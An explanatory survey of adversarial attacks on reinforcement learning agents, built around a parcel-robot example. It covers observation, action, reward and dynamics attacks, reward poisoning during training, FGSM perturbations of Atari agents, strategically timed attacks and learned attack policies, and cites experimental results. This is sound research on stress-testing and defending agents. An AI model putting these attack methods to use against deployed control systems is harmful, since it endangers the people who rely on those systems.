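# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents: what attackers aim for and how uncertainty in the environment helps or hinders them

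## What is a reinforcement learning agent, and where can it be attacked?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. Engineers use the method for games, robots, driving and controlling power grids. An adversarial attack deliberately interferes with what the agent sees, does or learns from. The agent under attack is often called the victim.

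Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to an office. A short route crosses polished tiles, where its wheels sometimes slip, and a longer one runs over carpet, where they never do. At each time step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image or a position reading, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a single number that scores what just happened, and enters a new state. The state is the true situation, including anything that affects what can happen next. This loop repeats until the parcel arrives or the robot crashes, which ends the episode.

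Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's camera and motors therefore belong to the environment, as does the computation of its reward, and only the decision rule belongs to the agent. This is a security concern because every signal that reaches the rule and every command that leaves it passes through parts that the agent does not control and an attacker might.

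### The Markov decision process

The usual model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of sets of states $S$ and actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a transition kernel $P$, the table of probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's chapter on the model, this is a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if the tiles are wetter just after cleaning, the state must include the time since the last cleaning.

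Often the agent sees only part of the state. The robot's camera may show the tiles but miss the film of water on them. A partially observable MDP models such cases by adding a rule for how likely each observation is in each state.

For the robot, with invented numbers, the table looks like this:

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | Take the tiles | Middle tile | 0.8 | 0 |
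| Mail room | Take the tiles | Against the wall (end) | 0.2 | −5 |
| Middle tile | Drive on | Office (end) | 0.8 | +10 |
| Middle tile | Drive on | Against the wall (end) | 0.2 | −5 |
| Mail room | Take the carpet | First carpet square | 1 | 0 |
| First or second carpet square | Drive on | Next carpet square | 1 | 0 |
| Third carpet square | Drive on | Office (end) | 1 | +10 |

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

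$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and near 1, rewards far in the future count too. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. An attacker who can subtract 1 from every reward can therefore lower the agent's discounted total by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

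The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. It satisfies a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big)$$

A state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent may take and the states it may reach. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can work out the value of the tile route in two steps, starting from the end.

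1. On the middle tile, the robot reaches the office with probability 0.8 and hits the wall with probability 0.2. The value is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 7$.
2. In the mail room, it reaches the middle tile with probability 0.8 and hits the wall with probability 0.2. The value is $0.8 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 7) + 0.2 \times (-5) = 4.04$.

The carpet route takes four moves and gives a reward of 10 on the last, so its discounted return is $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, and the robot should take it.

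On a run over the tiles, the robot gets a return of 9 with probability 0.64, −5 with probability 0.2 or −4.5 with probability 0.16. No single run returns 4.04, which is the average of these returns weighted by their probabilities.

Regret is the return that the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. A robot that takes the tiles here has a regret of $7.29 - 4.04 = 3.25$ per delivery. If the wheels slipped on only 5% of moves, the tile route would be worth 7.66, and a robot that took the carpet would have a small regret of 0.37 per delivery. The two routes are worth the same at a slip rate of about 6.4%.

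### Four points of interference

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four points in the exchange of information between agent and environment: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker can interfere at one or more of these points.

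An *observation attack* changes what the agent sees without changing the true state. For example, a doctored camera image might show the carpet route blocked when it is clear. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, that such an attack affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. If the robot still takes the carpet route despite the false image, the attack does no harm. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that these attacks are not feasible in many real applications because the attacker has to intercept the input stream before the agent acts on it.

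An *action attack* replaces the action after the agent has chosen it. The robot chooses the carpet, but a corrupted motor command sends it onto the tiles. The expected loss is the same 3.25 as before, even though the robot's decision was correct. Its camera still works, so it can see where it is at the next step.

A *reward attack* changes the reward the agent receives. It does not affect the behaviour of a robot whose policy is fixed, because the policy does not use the reward to pick actions. Schott and colleagues leave reward changes out of their survey for this reason, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise places them in training. McMahan and colleagues include reward attacks on a fixed policy, but they measure performance by the reward the victim receives, including any changes the attacker made. By that measure, an attacker could ruin a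 delivery robot's score even if every parcel arrived on time. Where the reward is only a record of performance, it seems more sensible to judge an attack by its effect on the deliveries.

A *dynamics attack* changes the environment, either by moving it into another state or by altering the transition kernel. Suppose the robot rightly takes a route over tiles with a 5% slip rate, and somebody then waxes the floor until the rate is 20%. The value of the route drops from 7.66 to 4.04, even though the attacker hasn't touched the robot's software, camera or motor commands. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common ways of simulating such attacks. In one, an adversary watches the current state and applies a disturbance, such as a push, at each step. In the other, the adversary sets a few physical parameters, usually once per episode, as when somebody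 waxes the floor before the run. The second method tends to give more plausible changes.

Timing matters too when the attacker changes the state directly. If someone shoves the robot after it has chosen its action but before it moves, the action is based on a position the robot no longer holds. If the shove comes after the move and before the next observation, the robot at least chooses its next action knowing its true position.

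Papers classify these attacks differently. Schott and colleagues count action attacks as a form of dynamics attack because, to the agent, a swapped command looks like a change in how the environment responds. McMahan and colleagues use the term "state attacks" for what others call dynamics attacks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds attacks on the agent's model, in which the attacker edits its structure or parameters. These attacks require breaking into the agent, while the others work through its environment or its connections to that environment.

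### The attack budget

An attacker who could put the environment in any state at any time could hold the robot against the wall for ever, which would teach researchers little. Researchers therefore give the attacker a budget, which limits how large or frequent its changes may be, or how many resources they may use. Some changes are physically impossible, and others would raise suspicion.

McMahan and colleagues write the limit as a set of permitted manipulations at each point. For an observation $o$ in state $s$, the attacker may substitute only observations from a set $\mathcal{B}(s,o)$, which might contain only images that look much like the true one. The most common version for images and sensor readings is a bound on size,

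$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the true observation, $x'$ the altered one, and the bars measure the distance between them. With the measure known as $L_\infty$, the bound means that no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. For changes to the dynamics, some attacks instead measure the cost by KL divergence, which gauges how different two probability distributions are.

A bound on each step does not limit how often the attacker may strike, so two attacks with the same $\epsilon$ can have very different budgets if one alters every frame and the other only a few. Under a cap of, say, three interventions per episode, whether the attacker can act again depends on how many it has already used, so the model's state must include the number remaining.

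### Poisoning and deployment-time attacks

Wu and colleagues also sort attacks by when they occur. Poisoning attacks corrupt rewards, observations or dynamics while the agent is learning, and deployment-time attacks target an agent whose policy is already fixed.

To see the difference in the robot example, suppose the robot has a 20% chance of slipping on each tile and an attacker tampers with the rewards during training. Erasing the −5 penalty for crashes would raise the apparent value of the tile route only to 5.76, still less than the carpet's 7.29. But adding a false bonus of 5 for reaching the middle tile would raise it from its true value of 4.04 to $4.04 + 0.8 \times 5 = 8.04$. A robot that learns accurately from these rewards will choose the tiles. If its training then stops, it will keep losing 3.25 per delivery, compared with taking the carpet, even after the attacker has left.

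An attacker who swaps motor commands after deployment has no such lasting effect, because the next delivery goes over the carpet once the swapping stops. Poisoning has a practical difficulty, however. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* notes that it usually assumes privileged access to the environment's dynamics, the agent's internals or its communication channels. Agents that keep learning after deployment are exposed to both kinds of attack.

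### Randomness and ignorance

Environmental uncertainty includes both randomness and ignorance, and the robot on the slippery floor can face both. Slips are random, so even if the slip rate is known to be exactly 20%, nobody can tell whether the next move will be a slip. The robot may also not know that the rate is 20%.

Researchers usually call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) illustrates the difference with arcade games. An agent built for arcade games in general has epistemic uncertainty because it does not know which game it will face or how that game behaves. If the game turns out to be Tetris, uncertainty about the next piece is aleatoric because its shape remains random however well the agent knows the rules.

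More data reduces an agent's ignorance of its environment but not the environment's randomness. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) gives the example of a biased coin, where each flip improves the estimate of how often it lands heads but the flips stay just as random. Likewise, after 100 moves on tiles with a 20% slip rate, the robot's estimate of that rate will typically be off by about four percentage points, and after 10,000 moves by about 0.4, but the chance of slipping on the next move is still 20%.

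Some hazards are uncertain only because the robot has not yet learned about them. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of obstacles that do not move. Once the robot has learned where a pillar stands, no uncertainty about it remains. The tiles involve both kinds of uncertainty.

How much an agent doesn't know is a separate question from how much it loses as a result. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* measures ignorance in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed on average to identify the environment. If the robot knows that the slip rate is either 5% or 20%, it lacks at most one bit, yet if it wrongly settles on 5%, it loses 3.25 on every delivery. More deliveries don't necessarily reduce its ignorance. A robot that always takes the carpet gathers no data about the tiles, so it can stay wrong about them indefinitely.

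### Who may be ignorant of what

The robot may not know the transition kernel, the state behind its observations, or that anyone is interfering. Its designers may not know what attack budget to expect, and McMahan and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a victim knows the attacker's exact algorithm.

Researchers usually call an attacker white-box if it knows the agent's policy or learning rule, typically including the parameters of its neural network. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has to infer what it can from the agent's behaviour, for example by probing it with different inputs or training a substitute that imitates it. Wu and colleagues also list grey-box attacks, which fall between the two.

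These labels mainly describe what the attacker knows about the agent, which is separate from what it knows about the environment. Someone who has copied the robot's software may never have measured how slippery the floor is, and a cleaner who knows exactly how slippery it is may know nothing about the software. The attacker may also not know how much damage achieving its goal would do, since that goal need not be a low return. If the robot picks its actions partly at random, even an attacker who knows its full policy can't predict the next action with certainty, and must account for this randomness as well as the floor's.

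McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker who knows both the policy and the environment can compute its best attack in advance. An attacker who knows neither can learn an attack by interacting with both. This second attacker is called "black-box", although in their protocol it still sees the true state, the observation, the action and the reward at every step. It isn't given the underlying probabilities, but it can estimate them from this data more easily than could a robot whose camera cannot see the water on the tiles.

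## How does attacking an agent differ from attacking a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, for example by labelling photographs "cat" or "dog". Researchers learned to fool classifiers before they tried to fool agents, and the first attacks on agents copied the earlier method. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the classifier attack as a search for the smallest change that alters the label:

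$$\min_{\delta} D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \neq f(x+\delta)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $\delta$ is the change to it, $f$ is the classifier and $D$ measures how different two images look. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Many attackers instead fix the largest change they will make, $\epsilon$, and look for the change within that limit that most increases the classifier's loss $J$, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability.

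The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one cheap calculation. For every pixel, it works out whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Tiny changes to the inputs add up because they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 28,224 inputs whose weights have an average size of 0.01. Moving every input by 0.001 in the harmful direction shifts the output by $28{,}224 \times 0.01 \times 0.001$, or about 0.28.

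### From photographs to Atari games

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied FGSM to agents that play Atari video games. Each agent received the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The attacker altered this input at every time step.

FGSM needs a true label, and a game screen has none. Huang and colleagues instead used the action the agent ranked highest, assuming that the agent already played well. DQN, one of their three training methods, needed a further adjustment. A DQN agent estimates the return from each action, called the action's Q-value, and always takes the action with the highest one. A very small change to the image usually doesn't change that choice, so FGSM has no gradient to follow. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities, but only for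 the attacker's calculation.

The experiments covered four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and agents trained by DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO and A3C train a network to output action probabilities directly. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 0.001$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's return by half or more. DQN agents tended to suffer most. Changing a few pixels by a large amount did more damage than changing all of them slightly. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one.

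The 0.001 change is strikingly small, but making it required a lot of access. Ordinary image formats store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so rounding would erase it. An attacker can't make such a change with paint or a sticker and has to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, just before they reach the network.

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers without access to the agent's network, who computed their changes on a substitute policy for the same game and applied them to the real agent. This worked less well, especially when the substitute was trained with a different method, but it still lowered the return significantly in most games. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found computed changes an order of magnitude more effective than random noise. The harm therefore comes mainly from the direction of the change, as it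 does with classifiers.

### What does not carry over

Lin and colleagues call Huang's method the uniform attack because it attacks at every step and computes each perturbation separately. They argue that it ignores several features of the agent's problem.

Someone attacking a classifier counts every wrong label as one success, but nobody tells an agent which action is correct, and wrong actions lower its expected return by different amounts. Suppose the parcel robot from the previous section could also stand still for one step. A false image that makes it pause in the mail room delays the carpet route, so its expected return falls from 7.29 to $0.9 \times 7.29 = 6.56$, a loss of 0.73. A false image that sends it over the slippery tiles lowers the expected return by 3.25.

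Many wrong actions don't affect an agent's score. Lin and colleagues give the example of Pong, where the agent can move its paddle the wrong way while the ball is far away and still get back in time. In the game they illustrate, a small perturbation at step 25 made no difference to the score, but one at step 84, with the ball about to arrive, made the agent miss.

An agent's observations also form a sequence in which each image resembles the one before. Altering all of them gives a detector more evidence. If the attacker alters only some, it has to choose which, and an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible attack schedules, or more than $10^{30}$ for 100 steps.

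Finally, the agent's action affects what it sees next. A classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but a robot that takes a wrong turning finds itself in a different corridor. An attacker can use this to lead an agent somewhere step by step, as Lin and colleagues did with their enchanting attack. But the agent may also see from its new observations that it is in the wrong place and turn back.

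Agents can be vulnerable even without a neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built a small grid in which the agent looked up its best move in an exact table. The attacker could report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells. This made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach its target. The attack worked even though the table had no errors, because the right move in one cell can be terrible in the next. A perfect image classifier wouldn't protect such an agent if the attacker could falsify the position itself.

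### Choosing when to attack

Lin and colleagues proposed the strategically timed attack to address the timing problem. Ideally, the attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta_t$ and a switch $b_t$ for each step to minimise the agent's expected return. The switch is 1 if it attacks at that step and 0 if it doesn't, subject to $\sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the maximum number of attacks. Lin and colleagues considered this problem too hard to solve directly because its size grows exponentially with episode length, so they used a rule of thumb instead.

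The rule measures how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attacker acts when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, if the agent gives its three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, then $c = 0.86$ and the attacker acts. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, then $c = 0.03$ and it waits. For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues again turned Q-values into probabilities. They aimed for the agent's least preferred action, using a slower optimisation method than FGSM and limiting the perturbation size to 0.007.

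The tests used DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward by as much as attacking all of them. That figure averages the lowest attack rates that matched the uniform attack, found by trying a range of thresholds in each game. An attacker who must set the threshold before the first game may do worse.

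The rule also treats the agent's confidence as a measure of the stakes, but some training methods produce agents that are nearly certain of every action, including unimportant ones. For such an agent, $c(s)$ would be close to 1 at every step and be of little use for choosing when to attack.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed support, comparing both kinds of attack on the Atari game Breakout, where the DQN agent averaged 356 points undisturbed. When the attacker knew the agent's policy, FGSM on every frame cut the score to 34 and the strategically timed attack cut it to 58. When the attacker used a substitute policy instead, the timed attack cut the score to 68 and FGSM cut it to 118. He, Yu and colleagues attribute the timed attack's weaker result in the first case to the difficulty of identifying critical moments. Their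 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, however, because Lin and colleagues' timed attack also pushes the agent towards its worst action, while FGSM only pushes it away from its best.

### Wait or attack?

A threshold on the present state also ignores what is likely to happen next. A small example shows why this matters.

Suppose the attacker can interfere only once. Interfering now is certain to reduce the agent's total reward by 2. With probability $p$, a critical state follows in which interfering reduces the total reward by 10. Otherwise, interfering later doesn't reduce it at all.

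An attacker who waits for the critical state does expected damage of $10p$, so waiting is better than doing damage of 2 now if $p$ exceeds 0.2. At $p = 0.5$, waiting yields 5. An attacker who could foresee the future would wait only when the critical state was coming and would otherwise attack now, for expected damage of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. The environment's randomness therefore reduces expected damage by 1. Better knowledge of the probabilities would not help, because the attacker without foresight already knows that $p$ is exactly 0.5.

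When $p$ is above 0.2, the attacker waits, and this loss averages $2(1-p)$ because the critical state sometimes fails to arrive. When $p$ is below 0.2, the attacker strikes at once and sometimes misses the better chance, so the average loss is $8p$. The loss is highest, at 1.6, when $p = 0.2$ and falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

An attacker who considered each step separately would strike now and get 2. At $p = 0.5$, that is less than half of what waiting yields. A damage threshold of 5 would make the attacker wait, but that would be a mistake at $p = 0.1$, where waiting yields only 1. To set the threshold well, the attacker needs to know how the environment behaves.

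The same reasoning works for longer episodes. Let $d(s)$ be the damage from using the single intervention in state $s$, and $W(s)$ the value to the attacker of still having it. Without discounting,

$$W(s) = \max\Big\{ d(s),\; \sum_{s'} P_{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, W(s') \Big\},$$

where $P_{\pi}(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the undisturbed agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. This is a Bellman equation like the one for the agent's own value, except that the attacker is now the one making the decisions. It also avoids listing $2^L$ schedules, because the attacker only needs to know the present state and whether it has used its intervention.

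### The attacker's own Markov decision process

An attacker who can attack at every step can still make mistakes by treating each step separately. Russo and Proutiere (2019) point out in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* that gradient attacks rely on the agent's undisturbed policy or Q-values. Those Q-values are based on the assumption that the agent will act freely after the current step, which is false if the attack continues.

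For example, suppose an attacker can trick the parcel robot into a dead end, which loses it 2 units of reward, or into taking a step towards a staircase. The step normally loses it only 1, because the robot then turns round, so the dead end is the better attack according to the robot's own Q-values. But if the attacker can trick the robot again at the top of the stairs, it should plan two steps ahead and choose the stairs, because the robot will fall and lose 10.

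Russo and Proutiere showed that an attacker can find the best plan by solving an MDP of its own. The states are the true states of the environment. In state $s$, the attacker's action is to pick a false state $\bar{s}$ within distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. The agent sees $\bar{s}$ and acts on it, and the environment then responds to that action from the true state. The attacker's transition kernel is therefore

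$$\bar{P}(s' \mid s, \bar{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

An attacker who wants to minimize the agent's return receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker's expected total reward is an average over both the agent's random choices and the random responses of the agent's original environment.

An attacker with full knowledge of the victim and environment can solve this MDP by standard planning. Without that knowledge, it can run reinforcement learning against the victim. Learning is hard because the attacker has about as many possible actions as the environment has states. If the victim sees images, every image the attacker is permitted to show it is a possible action. Russo and Proutiere handled this with DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions that outputs a single perturbation.

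They first compared attacks on a grid of 6 by 6 cells. The agent lost 1 point per step until it reached either of two goal corners, and the attacker could misreport its position by one cell. Under the planned attack, the agent never reached a goal from 27 of the 34 non-goal cells. An attack in the style of Huang and colleagues kept the agent from the goals from only 10 cells and only delayed it from the rest. A third attack, which pushed the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value, kept it from the goals from 26 cells. On this small grid, planning gained little over a step-by-step attack that used good value estimates.

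The gap was wider on standard control problems. The table gives the average loss of return at $\epsilon = 0.05$, using the lowest-Q-value method as the gradient attack. In each case, the victim is the agent the attacker trained on.

| Environment | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, separate actions (DQN agent) | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Cartpole (DQN agent) | 6.3% | 16.5% |
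| MountainCar, continuous actions | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | no loss (0.4% gain) | 17.9% |

The learned attack was partly specific to the agent it trained on. On the first version of MountainCar, it reduced performance by an average of only 30% across several agents, including some it had not trained on, even at the larger limit of $\epsilon = 0.07$. In Pong, Russo and Proutiere let the attacker move one object, the ball or either paddle, by a single pixel. After training for 500 episodes, the attacker had driven the agent's score close to the lowest possible.

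### The state-adversarial model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put this kind of attack into a general model, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds one element to the ordinary MDP, a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. The value of a fixed policy $\pi$ under the best possible attack then satisfies

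$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big).$$

The agent chooses its action as if it were in $\hat{s}$, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state $s$. The attacker picks the false state that makes the total lowest, taking into account that it will attack again in $s'$.

One can solve the equation by starting with any guess for the values, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. Zhang and colleagues proved that this process always converges. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds bring it below 1% of its starting size.

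If we set $\gamma$ to 0, the attacker only has to minimise the next reward. This is close to the classifier problem, in which each input stands alone. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) draws a similar connection for an attacker who wants to bring a system into a particular condition. If one manipulated input is enough, the task is an ordinary attack on a classifier. If the attacker controls every action completely, the task is to find the shortest path. Most attackers fall between these cases and need an attack policy, which assigns a manipulation to each state.

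Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the policy that is best without an attacker does worse under attack than acting at random. That policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who shows the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others, makes it choose the wrong action every time and reduces its total reward to zero. A random policy still earns some reward because its choices don't depend on what it sees.

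They also proved a limit on the damage. The loss in value is at most

$$2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) R_{\max} \times D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size and $D$ is the most that a permitted false state can shift the agent's action probabilities. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is $182 \times D$. But no attack could cost more than 20 here, because values can only range from −10 to 10. The limit is therefore useful only when $D$ is below about 0.11. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it has to be below about 0.01. This is a worst case, but it shows how small changes in behaviour can compound over an episode. Nothing similar happens when a classifier labels separate photographs.

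The analysis assumes that the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. This doesn't weaken the attacker when the agent's policy is also fixed and memoryless, because the attacker's problem is then an MDP, and every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy of this form.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks to carry out such attacks on simulated walking robots. The strongest earlier attack had made the Ant and HalfCheetah robots stop moving, which left them with a small positive reward, less than a tenth of normal. The learned attack made them walk backwards and collect a large negative reward. The attacker had to run the victim's network repeatedly but did not need access to its internals. Zhang and colleagues rightly put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing these attacks. The theory guarantees that a best attack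 exists, but a trained neural network may not find it.

### Planning across all four points of interference

The state-adversarial model covers only false observations. McMahan and colleagues extended the method to attackers who can also change the state, the action or the reward. Their attacker may act up to four times within one time step, so they built a larger process, called a meta-MDP, to track the order of events. Its states record what has happened so far in the current step, starting with the environment's state and then adding the observation, the action and the reward in turn. At each stage, the attacker picks a replacement from a permitted set, which contains only the true value if the attacker can't interfere at that point.

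The attacker receives its own reward once per time step, after the last of the meta-MDP's four stages. The meta-MDP uses a discount factor of $\gamma^{1/4}$ per stage, so that four stages discount the future as much as one ordinary step. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.974 per stage.

McMahan and colleagues proved that the best policy for the meta-MDP is the best attack on the given victim, and that an attacker can compute it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. The number of meta-states is at most roughly the product of the numbers of states, observations, actions and possible rewards. A grid of 100 cells with five actions and three possible rewards would have at most about $100 \times 100 \times 5 \times 3 = 150{,}000$ meta-states, which a laptop can handle.

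They tried a 10-by-10 grid of this kind, in which the agent lost 20 points each time it entered a lava cell. The episode lasted 20 steps, and the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. Without interference, the agent had a value of 3. The attacker reduced this to −100 by using false observations to lead the agent into lava, and to −160 by replacing its actions. Directly moving the agent reduced the value only to 0, because an agent placed in lava could still observe its true position and left at once.

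The polynomial-time result assumes that the victim's policy stays fixed during the attack and that the attacker has the access to the agent and its environment described in the previous section. If the attacker alters rewards, the result also requires the rewards to have a finite number of possible values.

If the victim remembers a limited number of past observations, the attacker has to track them too. An agent that distinguishes 10 observations and remembers the last five has $10^5$ possible memories, so the computation needed for an attack can grow quickly.

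"Polynomial" can also be misleading for agents that see images, because it refers to the size of the full table. A single 84-by-84 image with 256 brightness levels has about $10^{17{,}000}$ possible versions. No attacker can list them all, so attacks on image-based agents rely on approximations such as trained networks. McMahan and colleagues avoid the table in one special case, when the environment and the policy are both linear functions of known features. The meta-MDP is then linear too, with at most one extra dimension, and standard methods for linear problems can solve it.

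### Planned attacks in 2025 and 2026

By 2020, researchers had the basic theory of planned observation attacks. More recently, they have mainly tried to make these attacks easier to train, extend them to new kinds of agent and get them past newer defences.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack called STAR, which concentrates on vulnerable states, such as critical leg positions in a walking robot. STAR outperformed two gradient attacks across a range of limits on perturbation size, most clearly at the larger ones.

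A larger size limit doesn't always help the attacker, however. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the best recent defences, which use diffusion models, can weaken size-limited attacks even when $\epsilon$ is large. Planning an attack well evidently helps little if a defence can remove the perturbations. The paper's own attack still aims to minimise long-term reward, but it uses a diffusion model to guide the false observations.

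Learned attackers are now a standard point of comparison. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that use a learned model of the environment, includes one called PA-AD among its baselines. Its attacker receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed and learns by trial and error within a limit on each perturbation.

He and colleagues argue that attackers like this one choose each perturbation without regard to earlier ones. Their attack, AAT, uses a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, which takes in past states, actions and perturbations. AAT also estimates each perturbation's advantage, meaning how much more it helps the attacker than a typical perturbation in the same situation. In the Breakout tests described earlier, with the DQN agent's policy known to the attacker, the agent scored 7 points under AAT, 34 under the simpler FGSM and 46 under PA-AD. An attacker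 that learns to plan can therefore do worse than a simple one if its training falls short. Across all their experiments, He and colleagues report that AAT outperformed earlier reward-based attacks by about 3%.

It isn't obvious why a longer memory should help the attacker, since the best attack against a fixed agent without memory depends only on the true state. AAT may do better because it is easier to train, or because a few game screens don't reveal the full state.

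An agent that keeps a running summary of past observations in memory can store the error from an altered image and act on it later, even if the image did not change its action at that step. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with learned models, therefore includes attacks on only every $n$th frame, to test how rarely an attacker can alter a frame and still destabilise the agent as errors build up in its memory.

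*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of waiting. The attacker jams the wireless link to a machine's motors, which then keep repeating the last command they received. This counts as an action attack because an old command replaces the new one. The attacker loses reward for time spent jamming and gains it when the machine crashes. With the controller fixed, the attacker's problem is again an MDP. Haroon and colleagues compared a learned attacker with a greedy one that jammed for as long as it could whenever a one-step forecast showed the machine becoming less stable. Both had the same information about the machine's state.

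In one trial with a pole balanced on a cart, the learned attacker waited for about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted. It then jammed the link in one burst until the pole passed its limit at 0.56 seconds. Against that controller, it needed an average of 0.40 seconds of jamming per crash, while the greedy attacker needed 0.91. Against a simulated drone under a conventional controller, the learned attacker needed 0.76 seconds and the greedy attacker 2.07. The learned attacker crashed this drone in every episode, while the greedy attacker crashed it in 58% of them.

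Planning didn't always reduce the jamming needed. With a simple pendulum, the greedy attacker needed about as little jamming as the learned one, though the greedy attacker failed in 13% of episodes against the conventional controller. Against two of the four drone controllers, bursts on a fixed schedule caused a crash with roughly half as much jamming as the learned attack (0.60 seconds versus 1.07, and 0.64 versus 1.24). Haroon and colleagues attribute this partly to their reward design, which encouraged the learned attacker to keep jamming even when the drone was close to balance.

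## What can an attacker be trying to achieve?

Most of the attackers in the previous section wanted the agent's return to be as low as possible. Others may want the agent to end up in a particular place, behave in a particular way, obey a hidden signal, learn slowly or make money for somebody else. Schott and colleagues give a general form that fits most of these aims, in which the attacker has a reward function of its own:

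$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R_{\xi}(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the attacker's rule for interfering, $\tau$ is everything that happens in an attacked episode, and $R_\xi$ is the attacker's score for that episode. The choice of $R_\xi$ matters because an attack that does very well by one measure can fail by another, and because chance events hinder some aims much more than others.

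### The lowest return

Here $R_\xi$ is the agent's return with the sign reversed, as in the previous section. Success is measured by comparing the agent's average return over many attacked episodes with its average return without an attack.

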